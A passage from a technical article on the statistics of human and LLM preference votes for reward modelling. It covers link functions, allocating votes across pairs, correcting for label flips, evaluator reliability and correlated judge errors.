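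The guarantee is weaker for a neural network that learns its own features. Part of Zhu and colleagues' bound for rewards that are not weighted sums does not shrink as the developer collects more votes. Sun and colleagues prove that a network working from fixed features recovers the true rewards, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows, but their worst-case rate is very slow when there are many features. With 50 features and a reward function that is smooth to second order, the bound on their measure of prediction error can shrink like n^(−1/26), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of compared pairs. Halving the bound would then take about 67 million times as many pairs. Practical reward models learn much faster, presumably because the rewards they fit are simpler than the worst case.

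### Two ways to spend 1,000 votes

With 200 features, a hundred pairs give at most 100 independent feature differences, which leaves at least 100 independent directions in the space of weights untested. If two answers differ along one of those directions, the votes provide no information about which is better, and more judgments per pair would not change this. A thousand varied pairs can cover all 200 directions, but with only five votes per feature the estimates are rough.

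With 50 features, either design can cover every direction. To see how evenly they do so, assume that the feature differences are independent standard normal variables and that most votes are nearly even. The mean squared error of the predicted reward difference for a new pair is then approximately

4d / (M(n − d − 1)),

and its square root is as follows.

| Features d | 1,000 pairs, one vote each | 100 pairs, ten votes each |
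|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | not determined |

The denominator equals the total number of votes minus M(d + 1). With the total fixed, each extra vote per pair therefore reduces accuracy as much as discarding d + 1 votes. This loss is small with ten features, but with 50, the set of 100 pairs would need about nineteen votes per pair instead of ten to match the set of 1,000. By chance, 100 random pairs leave some directions with less than a tenth of the average information, while with 1,000 pairs the worst-covered direction still has about 60 per cent of the average.

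Comparing new pairs also reduces the error from missing features. Suppose that each pair's true reward difference departs from the model's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, because evaluators respond to something the features leave out. Ten votes on one pair all share the same departure, so they don't average it out as votes on ten different pairs would. With 1,000 votes in total, the standard error of the mean reward difference is about 0.065 with one vote per pair and 0.081 with ten.

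The two designs take the same amount of evaluators' time, since each vote requires someone to read two answers. The larger set needs ten times as many answers, but a language model can write them cheaply. This helps explain why developers usually compare each answer once, as Sun and colleagues describe. Repeated judgments are easier to justify when outcomes are expensive to produce, as with a physical robot.

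### Choosing informative pairs

According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), developers typically sample several answers to each question and pick two at random for labelling. The paper's alternative, ODPO, selects the pairs before anyone votes. It computes the feature difference for every available pair, then finds the allocation of votes that best covers all directions. Comparing two excellent answers with nearly the same features reveals almost nothing about the weights.

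ODPO may assign several votes to the same pair. This is consistent with the log-likelihood, in which a second vote on a pair adds exactly as much information as a vote on another pair with the same feature difference. Repeating a pair does harm only when it takes the place of a pair that would have covered a neglected direction in feature space. Scheid and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than ODPO for picking good answers after training. But they assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and lie between −1 and 1, so the probability that an evaluator prefers the better answer in a pair is never above about 88%.

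Zhu and colleagues suggest a sequential version for developers who can collect votes in stages. At each stage, evaluators judge the pair whose feature difference the earlier votes cover least.

Covering pairs with larger reward differences is not enough, because a nearly unanimous vote gives little information about the size of the difference. Suppose the developer knows which features matter and wants only to estimate the overall scale of the rewards. The information from one vote is then proportional to x²p(1−p), where x is the reward difference and p is the probability that an evaluator chooses the better answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is largest at x = 2.4, where about 92 per cent of evaluators choose the better answer. One vote at that difference gives about as much information as seven votes at x = 0.5 or five at x = 6.

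### What the annotation experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested how the quantity, quality and pairing of labels affect reward models in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three open language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and two sets of questions from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model, which they treated as the truth, scored both answers to each question. A simulated evaluator then chose the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(βx), where x is the gap between the scores. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the error rate fell from 38 to 5 per cent.

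For each test question, the language model wrote 500 answers, and the trained reward model selected the one it scored highest. The "true" reward model then scored that answer. This tests whether the trained reward model ranks good answers highest, which depends only on the order of its scores. It does not test whether the recovered reward differences are the right size.

They compared the Bradley-Terry model with two ordinary classifiers. Each classifier was trained to predict from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning served as the reward. The classifiers did better in general and lost less accuracy as the error rate rose, but the Bradley-Terry model was better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. With β = 1 and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, the classifiers were consistently ahead and improved more steadily as labels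 were added.

The experiments do not directly compare more votes per pair with more pairs, because every additional label came from a new pair. The runs with different error rates are the closest evidence, since a majority vote among several evaluators also makes labels more accurate. But those runs all used 40,000 pairs, whereas a real developer would have to give up pairs to get more accurate labels. If evaluators are wrong 38 per cent of the time on every pair, a majority of three is still wrong 32 per cent of the time and uses three times as many votes.

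The clearest result was that comparing answers to different questions produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same question. The improvement was largest when the two answers to each question were of similar quality. When they were the best and worst of ten, comparing across questions helped little but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in reward as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary datasets probably contain many uninformative comparisons.

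Part of the explanation is that rewards vary more across questions than within one, so pairs drawn from different questions have larger differences and more accurate labels. If reward differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, evaluators with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise pick the better answer 67 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, they do so 78 per cent of the time. (The paper gives the same percentages but attaches them to the spread of individual rewards, which is smaller than the spread of differences.)

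It is doubtful whether this result carries over to people. The simulated evaluator scores all answers on a single scale, so it can compare a recipe with a proof as easily as two recipes. A person may have no settled view about whether the recipe or the proof is better, or may prefer the answer to the more interesting question. Comparing answers of clearly different quality to the same question would provide much of the benefit without this problem, but the developer needs some estimate of quality beforehand.

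### When one pair needs several votes

Repeated judgments are essential when nothing connects a pair to the others. If a developer wants the reward difference between two answers and has no trustworthy features for them, they can learn it only from votes on those two answers or on a chain of items linking them.

The same is true of an algorithm that needs an estimate for each pair as it arises, such as Zhang and Ying's. For such an algorithm, more pairs cannot fully replace more evaluators per pair, because averaging over pairs does not remove the bias from small panels.

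Testing the link itself also requires repeated votes. With one vote per pair, a developer can check whether answers that the reward model favours at 80 per cent win 80 per cent of the time. If they don't, either the link or the reward model could be wrong. Having large panels compare all three pairs from a set of three answers avoids this ambiguity. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C in 92.3 per cent of votes, while the probit link predicts 93.5 per cent. Distinguishing between these predictions takes about 1,900 votes on A and C, even if the vote shares for the other two pairs are known exactly.

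Developers may want to know how much evaluators disagree. With two votes per pair, the share of pairs on which the two evaluators differ is an unbiased estimate of the average of 2p(1−p), where p is the probability that an evaluator prefers the first response in a pair. A rate of 32 per cent could mean that evaluators split 80 to 20 on every pair, or that they split evenly on 64 per cent of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. A third vote does not distinguish these cases, because all three evaluators would agree on 52 per cent of pairs in both. With four votes, however, evaluators would split two against two on 15 per cent of pairs in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

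## Evaluators who guess, differ from one another or err together

The 1/√M rate assumes that M evaluators vote independently, that each has the same probability p of choosing A, and that p = σ(x). Real panels can violate all three assumptions. Some evaluators click at random, evaluators differ in how careful they are and what they want from an answer, and one misleading feature can sway many of them at once.

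### Random guesses

Christiano and colleagues did not fit the plain Bradley-Terry formula to people's choices between video clips. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator responds at random, whatever the clips show. Half of the random responses favour A, so the probability of a vote for A becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.9σ(x).

Their reason was that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. Under the plain logistic link, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward difference grows.

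Suppose that evaluators guess 10 per cent of the time and a developer ignores this. A true difference of 4 gives q = 0.934, which the inverse Bradley-Terry link turns into about 2.6. Since q never exceeds 0.95, the recovered difference cannot exceed ln 19, or about 2.94. Adding evaluators does not correct the error, because even ten thousand of them would only fix the estimate to within about 0.04 of 2.6.

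*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, models the two kinds of mistake separately. Its simulated evaluators have a sharpness β, which multiplies the reward difference inside the link, and a probability ε of reversing their vote. As before, a lower β only changes the unit of reward, but a higher ε shrinks large recovered differences much more than small ones, so changing the unit can't correct the distortion.

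### Undoing a known flip rate

A random response matches the careful one half of the time, so guessing on 10 per cent of votes has the same effect as reversing 5 per cent of them. If every vote flips with probability ε, then

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and therefore p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

A developer who knows ε can convert the observed share into an estimate of p and then apply the inverse link. The estimated reward difference then approaches the true difference as the number of evaluators, M, grows. But converting the share to p multiplies any error in the share by 1/(1 − 2ε).

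| Flip rate ε | Growth of the error in p | Evaluators needed for a nearly even pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |

Flips raise the number of evaluators needed far more for lopsided pairs. At a reward difference of 6, a standard error of 0.5 took 1,622 evaluators without flips, about four of whom dissented. With 5 per cent flips, those four cannot be told apart from roughly 80 accidental dissenters, so the same accuracy takes about 40,000 evaluators. Trimming is still necessary, since a unanimous panel gives a corrected share of 0.95/0.9, which is above 1.

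The same correction works when a program fits all votes together. Write ℓ(A, B) for the usual loss −ln σ(r_A − r_B) on a recorded vote for A over B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

[(1 − ε)ℓ(A, B) − εℓ(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the vote the evaluator meant to cast. For one pair with many votes, it is smallest at the reward difference that the corrected p implies. When direct preference optimization uses this loss, its error has a proven bound of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for a policy with d parameters and n comparisons. The proof assumes, among other things, that policies are log-linear.

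An older remedy, the conservative loss, adds the second term instead of subtracting it: (1 − ε)ℓ(A, B) + εℓ(B, A). It discourages extreme rewards, but it moves the recovered differences in the wrong direction because it in effect flips the votes a second time. For a true difference of 4 and 5 per cent flips, its minimum is at 2.1, compared with 2.6 without any correction.

Sometimes the flip rate is known exactly because the developer chose it. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) study a program that reverses votes at random before anyone sees them, so that no single recorded vote reveals what the evaluator thinks. They prove that the error from using the corrected loss has the same 1/(1 − 2ε) factor, and that no estimator working from the randomized votes can avoid a factor of this order when flips are frequent.

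They also analyse maximum likelihood with the adjusted probability q, the approach of Christiano and colleagues. Unlike the guarantee for the corrected loss, their guarantee for this method holds only if labels are flipped less often than evaluators genuinely prefer the lower-reward option in the pair with the largest reward difference. With a reward range of H = 3, the flip rate would have to be below 4.7 per cent, slightly less than the 5 per cent that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

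Outside privacy applications, developers have to estimate the flip rate ε, and estimates of large reward differences are very sensitive to errors in it. If the true difference is 4 and the flip rate is 5 per cent, a developer gets about 3.5 by assuming 4 per cent and about 4.9 by assuming 6 per cent. At a true difference of 1, the same mistakes change the estimate by less than 0.03. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes a known rate in its theorems and tunes the rate by cross-validation in practice.

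*CompassDPO* (2026) tested such corrections on a safety dataset with 0 to 30 per cent of the training labels reversed at random. The corrected loss slowed the decline in the trained models' performance, but performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. The theory predicts this for a dataset of fixed size, because at a flip rate of 30 per cent a comparison between two nearly equal answers carries only about a sixth of its original information.

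### Evaluators of unequal reliability

Suppose that half of a panel always guesses and the other half has sharpness 2, so that each careful evaluator picks A with probability σ(2x) when the true difference is x. The average sharpness is 1. If every evaluator had sharpness 1, a true difference of 2 would give A 88 per cent of the votes, and the developer would recover 2. In the mixed panel, 98 per cent of the careful evaluators and half of the guessers pick A. A therefore gets 74 per cent of the votes, and the developer recovers 1.05 by applying the inverse link.

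The gap arises because a panel averages its members' probabilities, not their sharpness. For positive x, the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so raising the sharpness of half the panel adds less to the average probability than lowering the other half's by the same amount removes. Any spread in sharpness therefore shrinks the recovered difference toward zero. With half of the panel at sharpness 0.5 and half at 1.5, a true difference of 2 would be recovered as 1.67.

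| True difference | Recovered if everybody guesses 10% of the time | Recovered if half always guess and half have sharpness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 1.10 |

The mixed panel gets small reward differences nearly right, because close to zero its vote share depends only on the evaluators' average sharpness. But that share never exceeds 75 per cent, so differences of 2 and 6 produce almost the same vote.

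If a developer draws new evaluators at random for every comparison, a larger M brings the estimates closer to the figures in the table, not to the true differences. A fixed panel adds another error, because its mix of evaluators can differ from the population's. About a third of ten-person panels from this population would contain either at most three careful evaluators or at least seven. With three careful evaluators, a true difference of 2 is estimated as 0.60 on average over many votes, and with seven as 1.64. Giving the same ten people more pairs would not reduce this error, but a bigger panel would, because its mix would usually be closer to the population's.

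### People who want different things

Careful evaluators may also disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose that A is better than B by 2 for 60 per cent of a population, perhaps because they like short answers, and worse than B by 2 for the other 40 per cent. The mean reward difference is 0.4. A gets 88 per cent of the votes in the first group and 12 per cent in the second, or 57.6 per cent overall, from which the inverse link recovers a reward difference of 0.31.

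No one in the population holds that reward difference, and it is not the population's average either. If the minority held a difference of −6, the mean would be −1.2, but the recovered difference would still be positive, at 0.12, because the minority was already choosing B almost every time and a stronger preference adds hardly any votes.

As in the divided town described earlier, the recovered number is only the log-odds of a vote for A. It gives the right probability for the next vote but does not measure how much people care. Nor can these numbers be added across comparisons, as reward differences should be. If the first group also prefers B to C by 2 and the second group prefers C to B by 2, the comparisons of A with B and B with C each give 0.31. Their sum is 0.61 before rounding, but a direct comparison of A with C gives 0.39.

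Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, explicitly adopt this reading and treat each evaluator's label as an unbiased draw from the population's share. They compare this to a weight-judging competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The comparison holds for the vote share but not for the reward difference, because a divided population has no single reward difference for the labels to average out to, as the guesses did to the ox's weight.

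Their framework also allows finer labels. They suggest telling evaluators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer the answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this label corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Finer labels could provide more information from each evaluator, but only if evaluators can predict how other people would vote, which is hardest when the population is divided.

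Adding evaluators makes the estimate of 57.6 per cent more precise but does not separate the two groups. Separating them requires votes from the same people on many pairs, so that a program can identify who votes alike and fit a reward to each person or group. In the first group, 12 per cent vote for B, from which the program would then recover a reward difference of 2.

### Errors that evaluators share

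Now suppose that everyone has the same values and the same care, but that something about a particular pair, such as misleading formatting, pushes all evaluators the same way. Their votes are then correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes on the pair, where chance determines the shared push as well as each person's private noise. The sum of M votes has M variances of p(1−p) and M(M−1) covariances of ρp(1−p). Dividing by M² gives the variance of the share:

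p(1−p)(1 + (M−1)ρ)/M.

Suppose each of M evaluators prefers the first response with probability p, and any two of their votes have the same positive correlation ρ. The fraction who prefer the first response then has variance p(1−p)(1 + (M−1)ρ)/M. With independent votes the variance would be p(1−p)/M, so the panel is only as precise as M/(1 + (M−1)ρ) independent evaluators. Survey statisticians call this number Kish's effective sample size.

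| Correlation ρ | Effective size, M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.1, a hundred evaluators estimate the reward difference about as precisely as nine independent ones, and no panel can do better than ten independent ones. For the pair A and B, where p is 0.80, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.13 in the vote share. Even with unlimited votes, the estimated reward difference would have a standard error of about 0.8, the same as with ten independent evaluators.

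If the evaluators' shared error varies unpredictably from pair to pair, votes on new pairs average it out, as they do the error from missing features. But if evaluators always favour the longer answer, the error recurs in every pair where the lengths differ, and a reward model will learn to reward length however many pairs or evaluators the developer adds.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a program that treats judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. This confidence can grow quickly. Suppose evaluators pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, A and B are equally likely to be better, and ten evaluators all pick A. If their judgments are independent, each vote multiplies the odds that A is better by 4, so ten votes bring the odds to about a million to one.

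If there is a 10 per cent chance that some bias makes every evaluator pick A regardless of quality, the odds that A is better are 5 to 1 after three unanimous votes for A but only 2 to 1 after ten. The later votes weaken the case for A because ten unbiased evaluators with an error rate of 20 per cent seldom all agree, so their unanimity is evidence of the bias.

Yang and colleagues' program allows for both explanations and decides after each judgment whether another is worth collecting. When further checks of the same kind cannot distinguish between the explanations, it can obtain a fresh label or refer the pair to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65 per cent compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the program needs a fairly good model of the biases from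 the start.

### Panels of language models

Developers often replace human evaluators with language models, which are cheap enough to poll in large numbers. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that these models' errors are strongly correlated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify sentence pairs, for example by whether one sentence follows from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. On the main dataset, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. On a test where the models chose between two answers to a question, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the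 1,000 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong in about one of every 5,000 unanimous verdicts.

Choosing stronger models does not stop judges from erring together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Five small open models, each given two prompts, made ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. This correlation is a rough estimate (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.68) because it rests on 400 pairs and few errors.

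Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent errors. Eleven mixed judges had an effective size of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for six leading models alone. However, the majority vote of the eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Effective size measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel with a larger effective size can still make more errors.

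A low average correlation can also hide shared errors. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20 per cent of pairs, chosen so that judges with a strong bias towards one position carried the majority to a wrong verdict. The correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of verdicts with at least 75 per cent support fell to 79 per cent. Such clusters also occur in unaltered data, where removing one cluster of correlated judges corrected the majority verdict in 104 of 319 pairs that it had got wrong.

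These studies measure correlation across many items, so the result can reflect items that are hard for everyone as well as errors that evaluators share. Suppose that people vote independently, but the better answer wins 95 per cent of votes on half of the pairs and 55 per cent on the other half. Errors then cluster on the second half, and two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.21 across all pairs, although they are independent on any single pair. Each person's vote would therefore still count as a full independent vote when estimating the vote share on one pair.

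Kohli tested this explanation by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation. Kohli also calculates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent evaluators. This result is harder to interpret because the calculation draws each person's label independently, using the recorded share of people who chose each label for that item. Any correlation it finds must therefore come from differences between items.

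Direct measurements of shared error in human panels seem to be lacking. Such error is difficult to measure because a shared bias and a genuine preference can produce the same votes from one panel on one pair. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the suspected cause, for instance by showing another panel the same two answers in a different order or format.

For inverting a link, what matters most is how closely a panel of models reproduces the human vote share. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the label shares of 32 models with those of a hundred people on three tasks of the kind that Kohli used. A small random sample of people also reproduces the full shares imperfectly, with a squared error inversely proportional to the sample's size. The models' error equalled that of a sample of 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 people on the three tasks.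 Extrapolating to an unlimited supply of similar models raised these numbers only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

When judging A and B, a panel equivalent to 3.4 people would typically have a vote share off by 0.22, compared with 0.13 for ten independent people. Part of that error is bias, since the models may lean differently from the population. Choosing the right models helped more than adding more of them. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate models with lower-ranked ones that made different mistakes, and the panel's vote shares moved closer to the human shares in all eight cases they tried.

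### Inferring noise from agreement rates

Many datasets have too few votes per pair to measure vote shares, but their creators report how often two evaluators agree. If evaluators voted independently and chose the better answer with the same probability p in every pair, two of them would agree with probability p² + (1−p)². An agreement rate of 73 per cent would then mean that p is about 0.84, and that the better answer's reward is higher by 1.65 in every pair.

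Some pairs are harder than others. On one of Kohli's datasets, where people chose between two hypotheses, a hundred annotators agreed unanimously on some items and split evenly on others. On another, at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items, although Kohli had selected the items to cover different levels of disagreement.

Suppose instead that reward differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 2.4, the Bradley-Terry model also gives 73 per cent agreement, but about a third of the pairs differ by less than 1 and about a fifth by more than 3. A developer who assumed p = 0.84 for every pair would plan for far too few evaluators on the pairs with large differences, where the standard error is largest.

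Even if all pairs were equally hard, guessing, shared errors and differing opinions would affect the reward difference inferred from agreement. If evaluators guessed 10 per cent of the time, 73 per cent agreement would correspond to a difference of 1.96. If their votes instead had a correlation of 0.1, some of the agreement would come from shared errors, and the difference would be 1.49. A population divided between fixed opinions could also agree 73 per cent of the time with no noise. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that evaluators are accurate, and low agreement may reflect close pairs or different values rather than carelessness.

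### Estimating who is reliable

Agreement is more informative when a dataset records who cast each vote. The classic method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has a correct label and that each evaluator has fixed error rates. It can start from the majority vote:

1. Treat the majority label of each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates against those labels.
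3. Recompute the probability of each label, giving more weight to reliable evaluators. If both kinds of error are equally common, a vote from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the log-odds, and one from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time adds 0.4.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method needs no trusted labels, because it estimates evaluators' accuracy from how often they agree. Let c_j be twice evaluator j's accuracy minus 1, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect evaluator scores 1. If errors are independent and equally common for both labels, twice the agreement rate between evaluators 1 and 2, minus 1, equals c₁c₂. Three people who are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time have c values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The developer can recover c₁ from these products as √(0.48 × 0.16/0.12)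 = 0.8. This requires at least three evaluators who judge many of the same items.

Shared errors make this calculation inaccurate. Suppose the first evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other two are right 60 per cent of the time but always vote alike. The formula then estimates the first evaluator's accuracy at 58 per cent and the others' at 100 per cent. Kohli's panels show a milder version of this problem. On the main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7 per cent of items and a simple majority vote on 72.0 per cent. Across four datasets, the method closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved.

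The method also treats a minority with different values as unreliable. If the 60 and 40 per cent groups described earlier disagreed on every pair, it would estimate that the minority is right 12 per cent of the time and count the minority's votes as evidence for the majority's choice. It also estimates only which answer is correct, not how much better that answer is. To recover the size of each reward difference x, a developer can give evaluator j a sharpness β_j and fit σ(β_j x) to all the votes together. Doubling every β_j and halving every x leaves the predictions unchanged, so the votes determine only relative sharpness.

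Users of a chatbot pose a harder problem, because each one judges answers to their own questions and nobody else votes on the same pair. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. An attentive user should favour the stronger model about as often as the population does, and a careless one only half of the time. If μ is the population's rate and a is a user's attentiveness, between 0 and 1, the user picks the stronger model with probability

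1/2 + a(μ − 1/2).

The votes alone cannot determine both a and μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and an inattentive one with a = 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60 per cent of the time. The method therefore needs a separate estimate of μ, and the paper suggests that engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to provide it. This may be too few when the models are close in quality. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the estimate could easily be 0.53 or 0.67. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time would then seem to have an attentiveness of about 3 under the first estimate, which is impossible, or about 0.6 under the second.

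Each user also has to cast many votes. Telling a fully attentive user from a pure guesser, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, takes about 60 votes if μ is 0.7 and about 265 if μ is 0.6. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style also looks like a careless one.

A developer can check hired evaluators more directly by mixing in pairs where the right choice is obvious, so that nearly every wrong vote is a slip or a guess. If 5 per cent of the votes on these pairs are wrong, the flip rate is about 5 per cent. With 200 check votes, the standard error of that estimate is 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a reward difference of 1 but not one of 4. These checks detect inattention, but they detect a shared taste for long or confident answers only if the worse answer in some of the pairs is longer or more confident.

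## When the assumed link function is wrong or unknown

The recovered reward differences will be wrong if the developer inverts the wrong link, a mistake that statisticians call misspecification. This is true even if the evaluators are attentive, vote independently and want the same things, and there are enough of them to measure every preference probability exactly. If the votes follow a link F and the developer inverts σ, the estimate of a reward difference x approaches σ⁻¹(F(x)) instead of x as the panel grows.

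Suppose 90 per cent of evaluators choose the better answer in one pair and 99 per cent do in another. The Bradley-Terry model puts the reward differences at 2.20 and 4.60, so the second is 2.09 times the first. Under the probit link they are 1.28 and 2.33, a ratio of 1.82, and under a linear link the ratio is 1.23. Changing the unit of reward multiplies both differences by the same factor, so it cannot make these ratios agree.

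If the probit link is right and the developer inverts the logistic one, they can choose a unit that makes the smaller reward difference correct, but the larger one is then 15 per cent too big. In a small panel, sampling error hides this mistake. At about 270 evaluators, the standard error for the 99 per cent pair equals the error from the wrong link. Adding more evaluators shrinks the standard error but doesn't correct the error from the wrong link.

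### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

The next table gives the ratio of the larger reward difference to the smaller one under four links.

| Vote shares for the two pairs | Linear | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 60% | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| 75% and 90% | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| 90% and 99% | 1.23 | 1.82 | 2.09 | 10.3 |

To see why the links agree on close pairs, write u for p − 1/2, the margin above an even split, and expand each inverse link in powers of u:

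- logistic: 4u(1 + 1.33u² + …)
- probit: 2.51u(1 + 1.05u² + …)
- Cauchy: 3.14u(1 + 3.29u² + …)

The factor in front of each bracket only sets the unit. The brackets first differ in the u² term. When the share is 60 per cent, u² is 0.01, so apart from the unit, the logistic and probit links differ by about 0.3 per cent.

When nearly all evaluators prefer the same option, the recovered reward difference depends on the tails of the assumed noise distribution. Under the logistic link, each tenfold drop in the share of evaluators who dissent adds about 2.3 to the difference. Under the probit link, each tenfold drop adds less than the one before, and under the Cauchy link, each tenfold drop multiplies the difference by about ten.

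*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of links, proposed by Stern, with the logistic and probit links at its two ends. Two players score points at random at rates e^(r_i) and e^(r_j), and the first to reach s points wins. With s = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. As s grows, the better player wins more reliably, and the curve, after rescaling, approaches the probit link. With s = 2, the reward difference implied by a 99 per cent share is 1.96 times that implied by a 90 per cent share.

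### How many votes it takes to tell two links apart

Large panels can test the link by comparing all three pairs among answers A, B and C, but the number of votes needed depends heavily on how lopsided the votes are. The next table assumes that A beats B by the same vote share as B beats C.

| Share for A over B and for B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit | A over C, linear | Votes on A and C to separate logistic from probit |
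|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 70% | 375,000 |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 90% | 8,100 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 100% | 1,400 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 980 |

The last column gives the panel size at which the two predictions are two standard errors apart, assuming that the developer knows the other two shares exactly. A real test would need more votes because those shares also contain sampling error. A linear link is much easier to rule out. When the first two shares are 80 per cent, it predicts that nobody prefers C to A, so a single vote for C over A refutes it. If the logistic link is right, there is about a 95 per cent chance that fifty votes will include at least one for C.

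The test is practically impossible for close pairs, but the choice of link hardly matters for them. For lopsided pairs, a thousand or so votes on one pair would be informative. A dedicated experiment could collect that many, but a typical reward-modelling dataset has only one vote per pair.

### A choice that depends on the ratio

An error in the ratio of two reward differences can change which policy is best. The bold policy described earlier gives an excellent answer two times in three and a poor one otherwise, while the steady policy always gives a plain answer. In this example, 90 per cent of evaluators prefer the excellent answer to the plain one, and 99 per cent prefer the plain answer to the poor one.

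Compared with the steady policy, the bold policy gains the smaller difference twice for every time it loses the larger difference, so it is better on average if the larger difference is less than twice the smaller. Under the probit link, the larger difference is 1.82 times the smaller, so the developer should choose the bold policy. Under the logistic link, it is 2.09 times the smaller, so the developer should choose the steady policy.

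In general, if the ratio is R, the bold policy is better when its chance of an excellent answer exceeds R/(1 + R). This threshold is 55 per cent for the linear link, 64 for the probit, 68 for the logistic and 91 for the Cauchy. A developer who doubts the link can at least repeat the calculation under several links. For example, a bold policy that gave excellent answers 95 per cent of the time would be better under all four.

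Comparing the excellent answer directly with the poor one could also help distinguish the two links. The logistic link predicts about eleven votes in ten thousand for the poor answer, and the probit link predicts one or two. Telling these predictions apart would take about 4,800 votes.

Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues shows that even this comparison can fail. In their example, the evaluator population may follow either a logistic link or a piecewise linear one, and both fit the same three vote shares. For positive x, the piecewise linear link equals 0.5 + x up to x = 0.3 and then rises about half as steeply.

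| Comparison | Vote share | Difference, logistic link | Difference, bent link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent over plain | 70% | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Plain over poor | 80% | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| Excellent over poor | 90.3% | 2.234 | 0.5 |

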